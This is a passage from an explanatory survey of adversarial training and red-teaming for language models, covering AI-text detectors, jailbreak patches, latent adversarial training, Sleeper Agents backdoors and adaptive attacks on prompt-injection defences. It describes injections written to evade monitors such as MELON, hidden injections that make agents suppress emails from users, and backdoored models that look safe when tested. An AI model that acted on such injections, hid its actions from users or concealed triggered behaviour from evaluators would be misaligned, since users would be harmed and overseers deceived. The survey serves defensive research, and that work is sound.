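3. The detector estimates the probability that the rewritten text is human. This probability is the paraphraser's reward, and the paraphraser also gets a bonus for varied rewriting.
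4. The detector trains on the human text, the original AI text and the rewritten one.
5. The cycle repeats until the detector stops improving on separate validation texts.

If $D(x)$ is the detector's estimate that text $x$ is human, the detector minimises the average of

$$-\log D(x_h)-\lambda\log\big(1-D(x_m)\big)-\lambda\log\big(1-D(x_p)\big)$$

Here $x_h$ is the human text, $x_m$ the original AI text and $x_p$ the paraphrase. The weight $\lambda$ keeps the AI texts, which are twice as numerous, from dominating the loss. If a paraphrase gets an estimate of 0.9, the paraphraser's reward is 0.9 and the detector's loss on that text is 2.3. Once the detector has learned to give it 0.1, the reward falls to 0.1 and the loss to about 0.1. The paraphraser then has to rewrite text in a different way to raise its reward again.

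Chen's test, with a paraphraser that RADAR had not trained against, gave these AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Original AI text | Paraphrased AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the words | 0.887 | 0.442 |
| Log-rank of the words | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.864 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's trained detector | 0.900 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |

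The first three methods rely on AI text being unusually predictable to a language model, and paraphrasing removes that predictability. The entropy method improved, but its original score was worse than guessing.

RADAR still resists ordinary paraphrasing but is much weaker against paraphrasing designed to evade detectors. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite AI text one token at a time, choosing at each step the candidate that a detector rated most human. With detectors set to flag only 1% of human texts, simple paraphrasing raised the share of AI text that RADAR caught by 8.57%. The guided version cut that share by 64.49%, even though the guide was a different detector. The average cut across eight detectors was 87.88%, so RADAR did better than average.

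RADAR also has a practical weakness that its AUROC doesn't show. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered the AUROC only from 0.874 to 0.857. But at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, RADAR caught just 24% of the original AI texts and 21% of the paraphrased ones. AUROC takes every threshold into account, but a school could use only the strictest, because the others would falsely accuse far too many writers.

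They also altered human texts, which most earlier tests had left untouched. On one collection, translating only the AI texts into another language and back raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956. When the human texts were translated the same way, the AUROC was 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of them as AI. It had probably learned to recognise signs of machine rewriting, which can also appear in human-written texts.

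Researchers have continued to train detectors against adversaries. According to *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), the adversary in GREATER, a 2025 detector, changes the words that most affect the detector's output, and the adversary and detector are updated together.

### Patching with an instruction or a filter

Retraining a large model is expensive, and a company that uses another company's model may be unable to do it. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, left the model unchanged and searched for a short text to add after every user query. Chen describes this as a min-max problem, which one can write as

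$$\min_d\;\max_{u\in\mathcal U}\;P(\text{harmful answer}\mid u\oplus d)$$

Here $d$ is the patch, $u$ is a prompt from the set $\mathcal U$ of possible jailbreaks, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. To avoid a patch that makes the model refuse everything, Xiong and colleagues gave each candidate a score that also counts helpfulness:

$$S=\alpha\log P(\text{refusal}\mid u\oplus d)+\beta\log P(\text{helpful answer}\mid b\oplus d)$$

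Here $b$ is an ordinary question, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring patches, replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between patches and has a language model rewrite them. It uses 100 harmful questions paired with refusals and 100 ordinary questions paired with good answers. Because these sets are fixed, the algorithm performs the minimization without a real maximization, in which an attacker would search for the worst prompt against each new patch.

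The results reflect this. The team tested the patch on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with attacks prepared in advance on the undefended model and with adaptive attacks that could query the patched one:

| Attack | No patch | Patch, fixed attacks | Patch, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a model complying (ICA) | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Gradient search | 99% | 2% | 39% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 97% | 3% | 47% |
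| PAIR | 100% | 4% | 84% |
| Tree search based on PAIR (TAP) | 100% | 2% | 84% |

PAIR had up to 25 attempts per request for the fixed attacks. The patch also lowered the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's, from 90% to 75%.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, which had stronger safety training, the average attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 3.8% for fixed attacks and was 15.9% for a partly different set of adaptive attacks, with no loss of helpfulness. All these adaptive averages were still lower than those of the rival patches tested. But the text for Llama 2, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," does not mention harm, so the search may have found a quirk of this model.

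In the same year, Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, a method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks, on the assumption that some will get through. When developers observe a new jailbreak, they use a language model to apply the same trick to many other harmful requests. They then retrain a filter on these variants, together with harmless prompts so that it does not block too many harmless requests. In the Base64 case, the model could turn one observed prompt into hundreds of training examples on different subjects.

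In Peng and colleagues' tests, one example of each jailbreak strategy was enough to greatly reduce successful attacks, though the reduction was smaller for versions of a strategy that differed from the observed one. This method deliberately patches observed jailbreaks, and the variants extend each patch to similar attacks. It depends on someone noticing the jailbreak, and it comes too late if the first success does serious harm. OpenAI applies a similar cycle to a live product, its Atlas browser agent, but uses its own attacker to look for attacks before outsiders use them.

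### Repeated rounds between two language models

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a language model as the attacker and retrained it along with the target, a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They started from about 2,400 prompts written by people and set some aside for testing. In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. The target answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness.

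The attacker trained on prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from the target. The target trained on its own answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, so a curt refusal was not good enough. Few answers qualified in the first round, so the team produced more by adding a safety instruction to the prompts. In the last round, the team sampled several answers to each prompt.

The safety reward model gave these rates of unsafe answers:

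| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same writers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the target in round 2 and then fell behind. After round 4, it found too few failures for another round of training, so Ge and colleagues stopped and suggested adding other attack methods or human testers.

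Human raters found a smaller improvement than the 85% fall in unsafe answers that the reward model had measured. On the held-out prompts, they judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before training and 8.0% afterwards, a fall of about half. Because the reward model had also chosen the training answers, the target could learn to give answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Still, the improvement carried over to prompts from another source and took far less human work than usual. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which people rated unsafe on 4.2% of the same prompts, had needed more than 350 human testers.

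The team also tried gradient search in place of the attacking model. The suffixes it produced were the most effective attack in round 1, but they worked much less well after one round of retraining, probably because their odd grammar makes them easy to detect. Training on them only modestly improved the target's answers to ordinary-language prompts. A very effective attack can therefore be poor training material if the target can detect it by its form.

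*MTSA* (2025) extended multi-round training to conversations with several turns. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dealt with errors in the reward model. Its attacker combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and more often uses combinations that have worked before. In one prompt, a forensics expert asks for a realistic deepfake to show a jury. The team checks whether the language model gives a harmful answer and whether the reward model scores harmful answers higher than safe ones. They repair the reward model first, then use it to retrain the language model.

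This raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 75% to 95% when the target was a small Qwen model. Repairing only the language model, with 3,000 attacks instead of 4,000, raised the share to 86%. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 7% to 10%. In a second round of red-teaming, the share of attempts that exposed a failure was 4.3%, down from 63.5%. That figure applies to readable, single-turn prompts, because Liang and colleagues did not design the method to stop suffix attacks.

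### Attacking the activations

Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench with a training method called R2D2, which targets suffix attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* gives the full name as Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes, updates them against the current model by gradient search, and trains the model to refuse the requests that contain them. Szegedy's team trained image classifiers on a similar changing pool of adversarial examples in 2013.

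The resulting version of Zephyr 7B, an open model, resisted gradient search much better than attacks written in ordinary language. This fits what Ge's team found when they trained on suffixes. On a test of conversation quality, the model scored higher than Koala 13B and came close to a version of Mistral 7B. The standard Zephyr scored substantially higher, but it had an extra stage of training, so the comparison does not show how much the adversarial training lowered the score.

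Gradient search is also slow, because it has to try many token swaps. Latent adversarial training avoids this by attacking the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These can change by any amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly, as with the pixels of an image.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into two parts. The first, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns the activations into an answer. In simplified form, the training objective is

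$$\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

For each prompt, the training data contain a harmless answer $y_i$ and a harmful one. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find a disturbance $\delta_i$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that pushes the model towards the harmful answer. The model then learns to give the harmless answer despite the disturbance. Training on a separate set of ordinary examples helps preserve the model's usefulness.

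One disturbance can represent many prompts that would have a similar effect inside the model, including prompts that nobody has thought of. This could make the repair generalise further than training on words. But some disturbances may not correspond to any possible prompt, and training against those could make the model less useful without making it safer. A real jailbreak may also move the activations further than the limit $\varepsilon$ allowed the attacker to move them during training.

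### Faults that training may hide

All these methods correct the behaviour that the adversary exposes, but they may not remove its cause. Suppose a model has learned to write insecure code in two situations, and the adversary finds only one of them. Training could remove the behaviour from both situations or only from the one the adversary found, and the adversary's tests could not distinguish the two outcomes. Redwood Research expects this problem to persist up to the most powerful systems, because a model trained on attacks that are not good enough to fool it may learn to defend against those attacks without becoming robust.

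In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

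Critics replied that the team had planted these faults on purpose, and that accidental faults may be easier to remove. Price and colleagues later found some support for this. They used a more natural trigger, news headlines about events after the model's training data ended, and found that ordinary safety training removed the hidden behaviour in the fairly small models they tested. Whether a hidden fault survives thus seems to depend on the model, the trigger and how the fault arose.

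Other researchers looked for the fault in the model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations, which might set off the hidden behaviour even if nobody knows the trigger. Anthropic also found that a simple classifier could use the activations to predict with very high accuracy when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But these models, too, had been deliberately trained to have faults, and that training may have left unusually clear traces.

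## 2025: adaptive attackers overturn the results of fixed tests

By 2025, developers could choose from many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Those figures usually came from fixed sets of known attacks or from general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences with adaptive attackers and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The result closely resembles the failure of the 13 image defences in 2020, and Tramèr and Carlini worked on both studies.

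### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the target repeatedly and uses each response to improve the next attempt. A static attacker writes the attack in advance and never revises it.

A defence called MELON shows how much each kind of adaptation can strengthen an attack. MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the emails and files that the agent read. Summarising should not require sending money or inviting a stranger to a workspace, so if the second run repeats an action from the first, MELON treats the action as the result of an injection.

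Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A fixed attack succeeded in 23% of cases, and an attacker that could only query the system succeeded in 76%. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's design, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was summarising a file, and its success rate rose to 95%.

### One loop, four attackers

All the attackers in the study repeat four steps. In the search attack, which the team used most often on agents, they work like this:

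1. Propose: a language model reads some earlier attempts, with their scores and the target's responses, and writes new injections.
2. Score: the program places each injection where the agent will read it and runs the agent. A second model rates from 1 to 10 how close the agent came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select: the program keeps the best injection in each of several groups, which differ in length and diversity, so that one successful trick does not crowd out the rest.
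4. Update: the program stores the new results, draws examples from them for the next proposal, and returns to step 1.

The rating in step 2 lets the attacker improve before its first success, as the headway reward did for the simulated car.

The second attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning. In each session it has five tries at a case and sees the target's answer and a score after each try. It runs 32 sessions per case, and training then makes the more successful approaches more likely. It also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The third attacker is the gradient search of 2023, which the team used on only one defence because it considers gradient attacks on text unreliable.

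The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it read their text, but nobody told them that a defence was in place or which one it was.

### What happened to the 12 defences

Seven of the defences protect agents without changing the underlying model. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text with special tokens, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks. MELON is the seventh. The team tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, first with the benchmark's standard attack and then with the search attack, which had up to 800 queries per case:

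| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
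| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search attack does show differences between the defences. Spotlighting seems to have protected GPT-5 Mini somewhat, although the team ran only one search per case and found that results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard resisted the search attack best on Gemini but nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

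Many successful injections looked like routine office messages. One that got past Protect AI's detector was a note about a company policy that required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A detector strict enough to catch such a note would also flag many genuine ones.

The other five defences did no better. RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks by the reinforcement learner and 96% of those by gradient search. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. The attacker evaded it by redefining the task, and the target then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

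The last three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model to resist attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack broke the other two defences in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers, too, became meaningfully more robust only when trained on attacks optimised against the model as it learned.

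The study did not test CaMeL and similar designs, an important group of defences. In these, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new action. The team left them out because their design would have made the attack fail in most test cases. Such agents can handle only tasks whose steps they can plan in advance, but the study gives no reason to doubt them on those tasks.

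Automatic scoring was also unreliable. The reinforcement learner attacking StruQ had to make the model output a particular term. It earned a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text whatever the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Where people still beat machines

The contest and the search attack both covered 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Each combination was beaten by at least one person, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

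The program was about as good as a dedicated individual, but a crowd succeeded in more cases. A developer whose artificial attacker finds no weaknesses therefore can't conclude that a group of people would find none. The people also didn't know what defences they were breaking, so it is hard to argue that the defences failed only because the team had studied their designs.

### Google's tests of Gemini

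Google DeepMind had encountered the same problem while protecting Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of artificial attackers that Google runs continuously against successive versions of the model. Seven researchers worked on both this paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

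In a typical test, a user has mentioned a passport number in a conversation with Gemini and now asks it to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the user and Gemini have discussed, so the same planted text has to work in many conversations. The team optimised each text on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on held-out ones.

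Three programs generated the attacks. Actor-critic uses one model to write an injection and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability Gemini assigns to the function call the attacker wants. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP, the tree search based on PAIR, uses only Gemini's output and measures how many edits separate it from the desired call. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, at least one program reached a success rate above 70% in every setting, and preparing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

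The team then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and tested each in the calendar setting. The table gives the success rate of the best attack from the three programs:

| Defence | Attacks prepared on the undefended model | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
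| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking Gemini to check itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that reads only the user's request and Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attack to the defence usually raised the success rate, but lowered it in two rows of the table. An attacker that knows the defence could always use the older attack instead, so the lower rates must mean that the search missed stronger attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences give the attack program a poor signal while leaving the model vulnerable, much as obfuscated gradients did in image classifiers. Evaluators should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

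The last two defences held up well in this test. The classifier in the bottom row doesn't receive the attacker's text, so an injection can influence it only through Gemini's response. But the attacker needed just one extra function call, and Shi and colleagues caution that these defences may do worse against attacks with several steps. The warning defence instructs Gemini not to reveal private information, which could also stop it from sharing such information when the user wants it to.

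For Gemini 2.5, Google used the attacks as training data. The team generated thousands of successful injections, paired each with a response that ignored it and completed the user's task, and trained the model on these pairs. It also trained the model by reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar one. The team then ran the attack programs afresh on the new model:

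| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss in ordinary performance. Training almost eliminated the attacks made of random tokens, but it was much less effective against TAP's fluent instructions.

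Before these tests, the team had tried a large set of attacks written for Gemini 2.0 on the new model. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and the team notes that stopping there would have led it to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness. The 18% averages over many injections and several tools, while TAP's 94.6% is for the single best injection in one setting, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The rate for the best injection is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one text that works. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar setting to 6.2%, lower than with either measure alone.

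### Public contests

Contests are a check on artificial attackers, because people may find attacks that the developer's programs miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and at least once against every model. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to experts at the UK and US government AI institutes.

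Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks by the user 5.7%, which suggests that agents were much worse at resisting malicious instructions in what they read than at refusing a user. The average success rate was 12.7%. This is higher than the 3.4% implied by 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, and higher than the rates Gray Swan gives, which range from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model. The paper counts successes per user session, which may explain part of the difference.

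The organisers also selected 4,700 attacks from the contest and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with a single query per scenario, and most approached 100% with 10 queries.

The later contest that CAISI helped to analyse focused on indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also required the attack to stay hidden from the user in most scenarios, which most earlier tests had not done. In one scenario, an injected email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

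Most scenarios therefore had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the final reply met the scenario's criteria, such as concealing the attack. Contestants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when it looked promising. The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

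The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all of them. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as attempts continued, so the contest did not exhaust the available attacks on any of them.

Dziemian and colleagues then took a selection of successful attacks and tried each on the other models. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones can therefore make it look safer than it is. One template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

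Contests are getting harder to run as models improve. Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with a contest on indirect injection, offering $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until November 2. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told *Fortune* that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. He thinks models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). If he is right, developers will have to rely more on artificial attackers just as it becomes harder to compare those attackers with human ones.

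### Are these attackers realistic?

Developers can reply that real attackers have fewer advantages than those in the tests. Google's tests assume unlimited queries and no monitoring, and they omit the extra safeguards around the public version of Gemini. In the injection contest, participants saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

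Nasr and colleagues say they make assumptions that favour the attacker because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, because secrets leak. A defence can legitimately rely on an attack needing too much computing, as encryption does, but a few days of computing is very little by comparison.

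The developers' reply is weak on the number of queries. When the search attack on AgentDojo succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. A query limit would have to be very strict to prevent that, and an attacker can practise on a private account or a similar model. Secrecy helped MELON a little, but the attack designed without knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time.

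A better argument is that real attackers may get less feedback than the search attacker, which saw the agent's output and, when facing a detector, the detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may see neither. Failed attempts can also alert the company, and a detector that stops careless attackers is useful even if a determined one can get past it. A developer who relies on such obstacles should include them in the test and measure how much they reduce the attacks' success rate.

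The contest figures could also understate the danger. They average over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker might succeed against Opus far more often than 0.5% of the time. Attackers also had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a longer exchange.

### What a robustness claim has to state

A success rate needs four pieces of information before anyone can interpret it or, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, compare it with another.

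The first is the number of attempts, counting queries used to prepare an attack separately from tries against the victim, because an attacker may practise thousands of times and then send a single email. The report should also define what counts as an attempt, since the injection contest's overall rate is four times higher per submission than per attempt.

Evaluators should then state whether the attacker saw only the target's answers or also probabilities, weights, the agent's actions or a detector's scores. They should state separately whether the attacker knew the defence and whether it could improve its attacks by querying the defended system, because the word "adaptive" alone does not distinguish these.

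Finally, they should describe the judge, including what counts as success and how often people checked the verdicts. In this form, Google's result for Gemini 2.5 is that TAP, seeing only the model's output, used 2,160 queries to that model to prepare one calendar invitation. In held-out conversations, the invitation obtained the passport number 94.6% of the time, as judged by a program that checked for the exact function call.

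## From December 2025: a standing adversary around deployed products

A success rate like Google's for Gemini 2.5 goes out of date as the model and the attacks on it change. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI described how it continually runs an artificial attacker against its Atlas browser agent, which is already in use, and repairs the agent after each new finding.

### One attack's path through the loop

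The email that made the agent resign on its user's behalf came from this attacker. OpenAI describes the process behind such an attack and the repairs that follow it, which in this case would look like this:

1. The attacker, a language model, drafts an email meant to make the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter.
2. Before settling on the draft, the attacker sends it to a simulator, which works out what the agent would do if it came across this email while writing an out-of-office reply.
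3. The simulator returns a full trace, with every action the agent took and its reasoning at each step.
4. The attacker rewrites the email in the light of the trace and runs the simulation again. It repeats this several times before it commits to a final version.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's task, giving priority to attacks that still work.
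6. Engineers use the same traces to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions placed in its context.
7. OpenAI releases the new version, and the search continues.

The trace helps the attacker by showing why an attempt failed, which a bare verdict of "failed" would not. If no letter goes out, the agent may never have opened the email, in which case the attacker needs a better subject line. Or it may have read the email but refused to follow a stranger's instructions, in which case the attacker needs a better pretext.

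OpenAI also looks for attacks by outsiders. When it finds one, it imitates the technique inside the loop and changes the product to resist it. The rapid-response method of 2024 worked only from jailbreaks that someone had already used.

According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers found simple failures, such as making an agent output a certain phrase or call one wrong tool. OpenAI's attacker could get an agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. One new class of attacks prompted the December update.

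### The developer's advantages and the missing numbers

OpenAI hopes three advantages will keep it ahead of outside attackers. It can read the agent's reasoning, which it does not show to users. It knows its own defences and has full access to its models. It can also use far more computing power to search for attacks, and its own attacker improves whenever the underlying language model does.

The second advantage is real, because knowing the defence made Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON more successful. But outsiders have an advantage too. They need only one attack that the developer has missed, so a developer can find most attacks and still be exposed. Suppose OpenAI has found and repaired 90% of all workable strategies, and outsiders come up with 20 of them at random. The chance that OpenAI has already repaired all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. In practice, both sides probably find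 the easiest attacks first, so the overlap would be larger.

OpenAI did not publish the agent's attack success rate before or after retraining, the number of attacks found, the computing power used, or the effect on ordinary tasks. The post is therefore good evidence that a company can run such a loop on a live product, but only weak evidence of how much safer the product became. Without a test on held-out attacks, nobody outside the company can tell whether the December update helps the agent resist new attacks or only those used in retraining. OpenAI claimed only "early promise". It did publish measurements for a later attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026.

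### Repairing the system around the model

Changing the safeguards around a model is quicker than retraining it, and an adversary can drive these changes too. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that makes only such changes. An attacking agent (the red team) and a repairing agent (the blue team) take turns on the same system. Neither agent's weights change, and both start afresh each round. Only the system improves, becoming harder to attack as repairs accumulate.

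In the first experiment, the system was a web application for managing a pharmacy, with 10 known security flaws. Each round went as follows:

1. The attacker explored the running application for up to 30 turns and tried to break in.
2. When it succeeded, it wrote a report that named the vulnerable file, quoted the faulty code and explained the cause.
3. The repairer used the report to find the fault and change the code.
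4. It restarted the application and checked that the flaw was gone and the service still worked. If the repair had failed, it could try up to three more times.

The loop ran for up to five rounds. For comparison, Huang and colleagues had a team of cooperating agents look for flaws and repair them, with no attacker.

A repairer can stop an attack by removing the feature under attack. For example, it could delete the login page, but then nobody could log in. The team therefore counted a flaw as defended only if the attack failed and the service still worked. By this measure, the loop overtook the cooperating agents in round 3, when it defended 80% of flaws, and it reached 90% in round 5. The loop caused no loss of service, while up to 60% of the cooperating agents' repairs stopped an attack but broke the service.

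Huang and colleagues think the attacker's reports made the difference, because they showed the repairer exactly where to look and left it less reason to make sweeping changes. The loop also processed 18% fewer tokens than the cooperating agents, even though it included an attacker.

But the 90% may overstate how well the repairs worked, because the repairer gets credit whenever an attack fails, even if the attacker was not good enough. The attacker found only seven working exploits over the five rounds, so it had probably never managed to exploit at least some of the nine defended flaws. The test also covered only ten flaws in a single application.

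In the second experiment, a filter protected a small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, by checking each incoming prompt against written rules. The attacker took harmful requests from HarmBench and had up to 30 attempts to get each one past the filter. A second model then analyzed the successful prompts and wrote more general rules to block them. To catch rules that were too broad, the team tested each new version on harmless prompts, three for every harmful one.

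| | At the start | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the filter held out against the current attacker | 0% | 45% |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Prompts blocked from JailbreakBench, a public test set | 96% | 99% |

The original filter blocked nearly everything in the public test set but nothing from an attacker that could adapt to it. After four rounds, the attacker still succeeded on more than half of the requests, but needed much more effort to do so. False alarms stayed low. Each new version also did better against the attacks from earlier rounds, whereas the spam filter of 2004 had become vulnerable to old attacks again. One reason may be that this repairer added new rules to the existing ones, while the spam filter adjusted its scores to the latest mail.

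At commercial prices, the fourth round would have cost $4.31, compared with $1.00 for the first. A company could easily afford to repeat this after every change to a product.

### When to release a retrained filter

A loop that runs continuously keeps producing new filters, and some will be worse than the ones they replace. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of an October 2026 conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a gate for deciding which new filters to release.

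Bolloju's filter predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its author wants, and how the author has disguised it. His team had almost no real attacks to learn from at first, so they generated artificial ones for many combinations of goal and disguise, and used an automatic judge to check the labels. Once the filter was in use, real attacks arrived too rarely to keep it up to date. The team now has agents invent new attacks, wrap them in several layers of disguise and try them on the live filter.

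Two kinds of error go into the next round of training: confirmed attacks that the filter missed, and legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. The team releases a retrained filter only if it meets two conditions, which one can write as

$$\text{recall}_{\text{new}}\ge\text{recall}_{\text{old}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{false-alarm rate}_{\text{new}}\le b$$

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and $b$ is the largest share of harmless prompts that the team is willing to block.

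Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of which are attacks. The current filter catches 90 of them and blocks 0.2% of harmless prompts, or about 2,000. A retrained filter catches 95 but blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts, or about 5,000. It would stop five more attacks a day but wrongly block about 3,000 more prompts. If the team allows at most 0.3% of harmless prompts to be blocked, it would not release the retrained filter.

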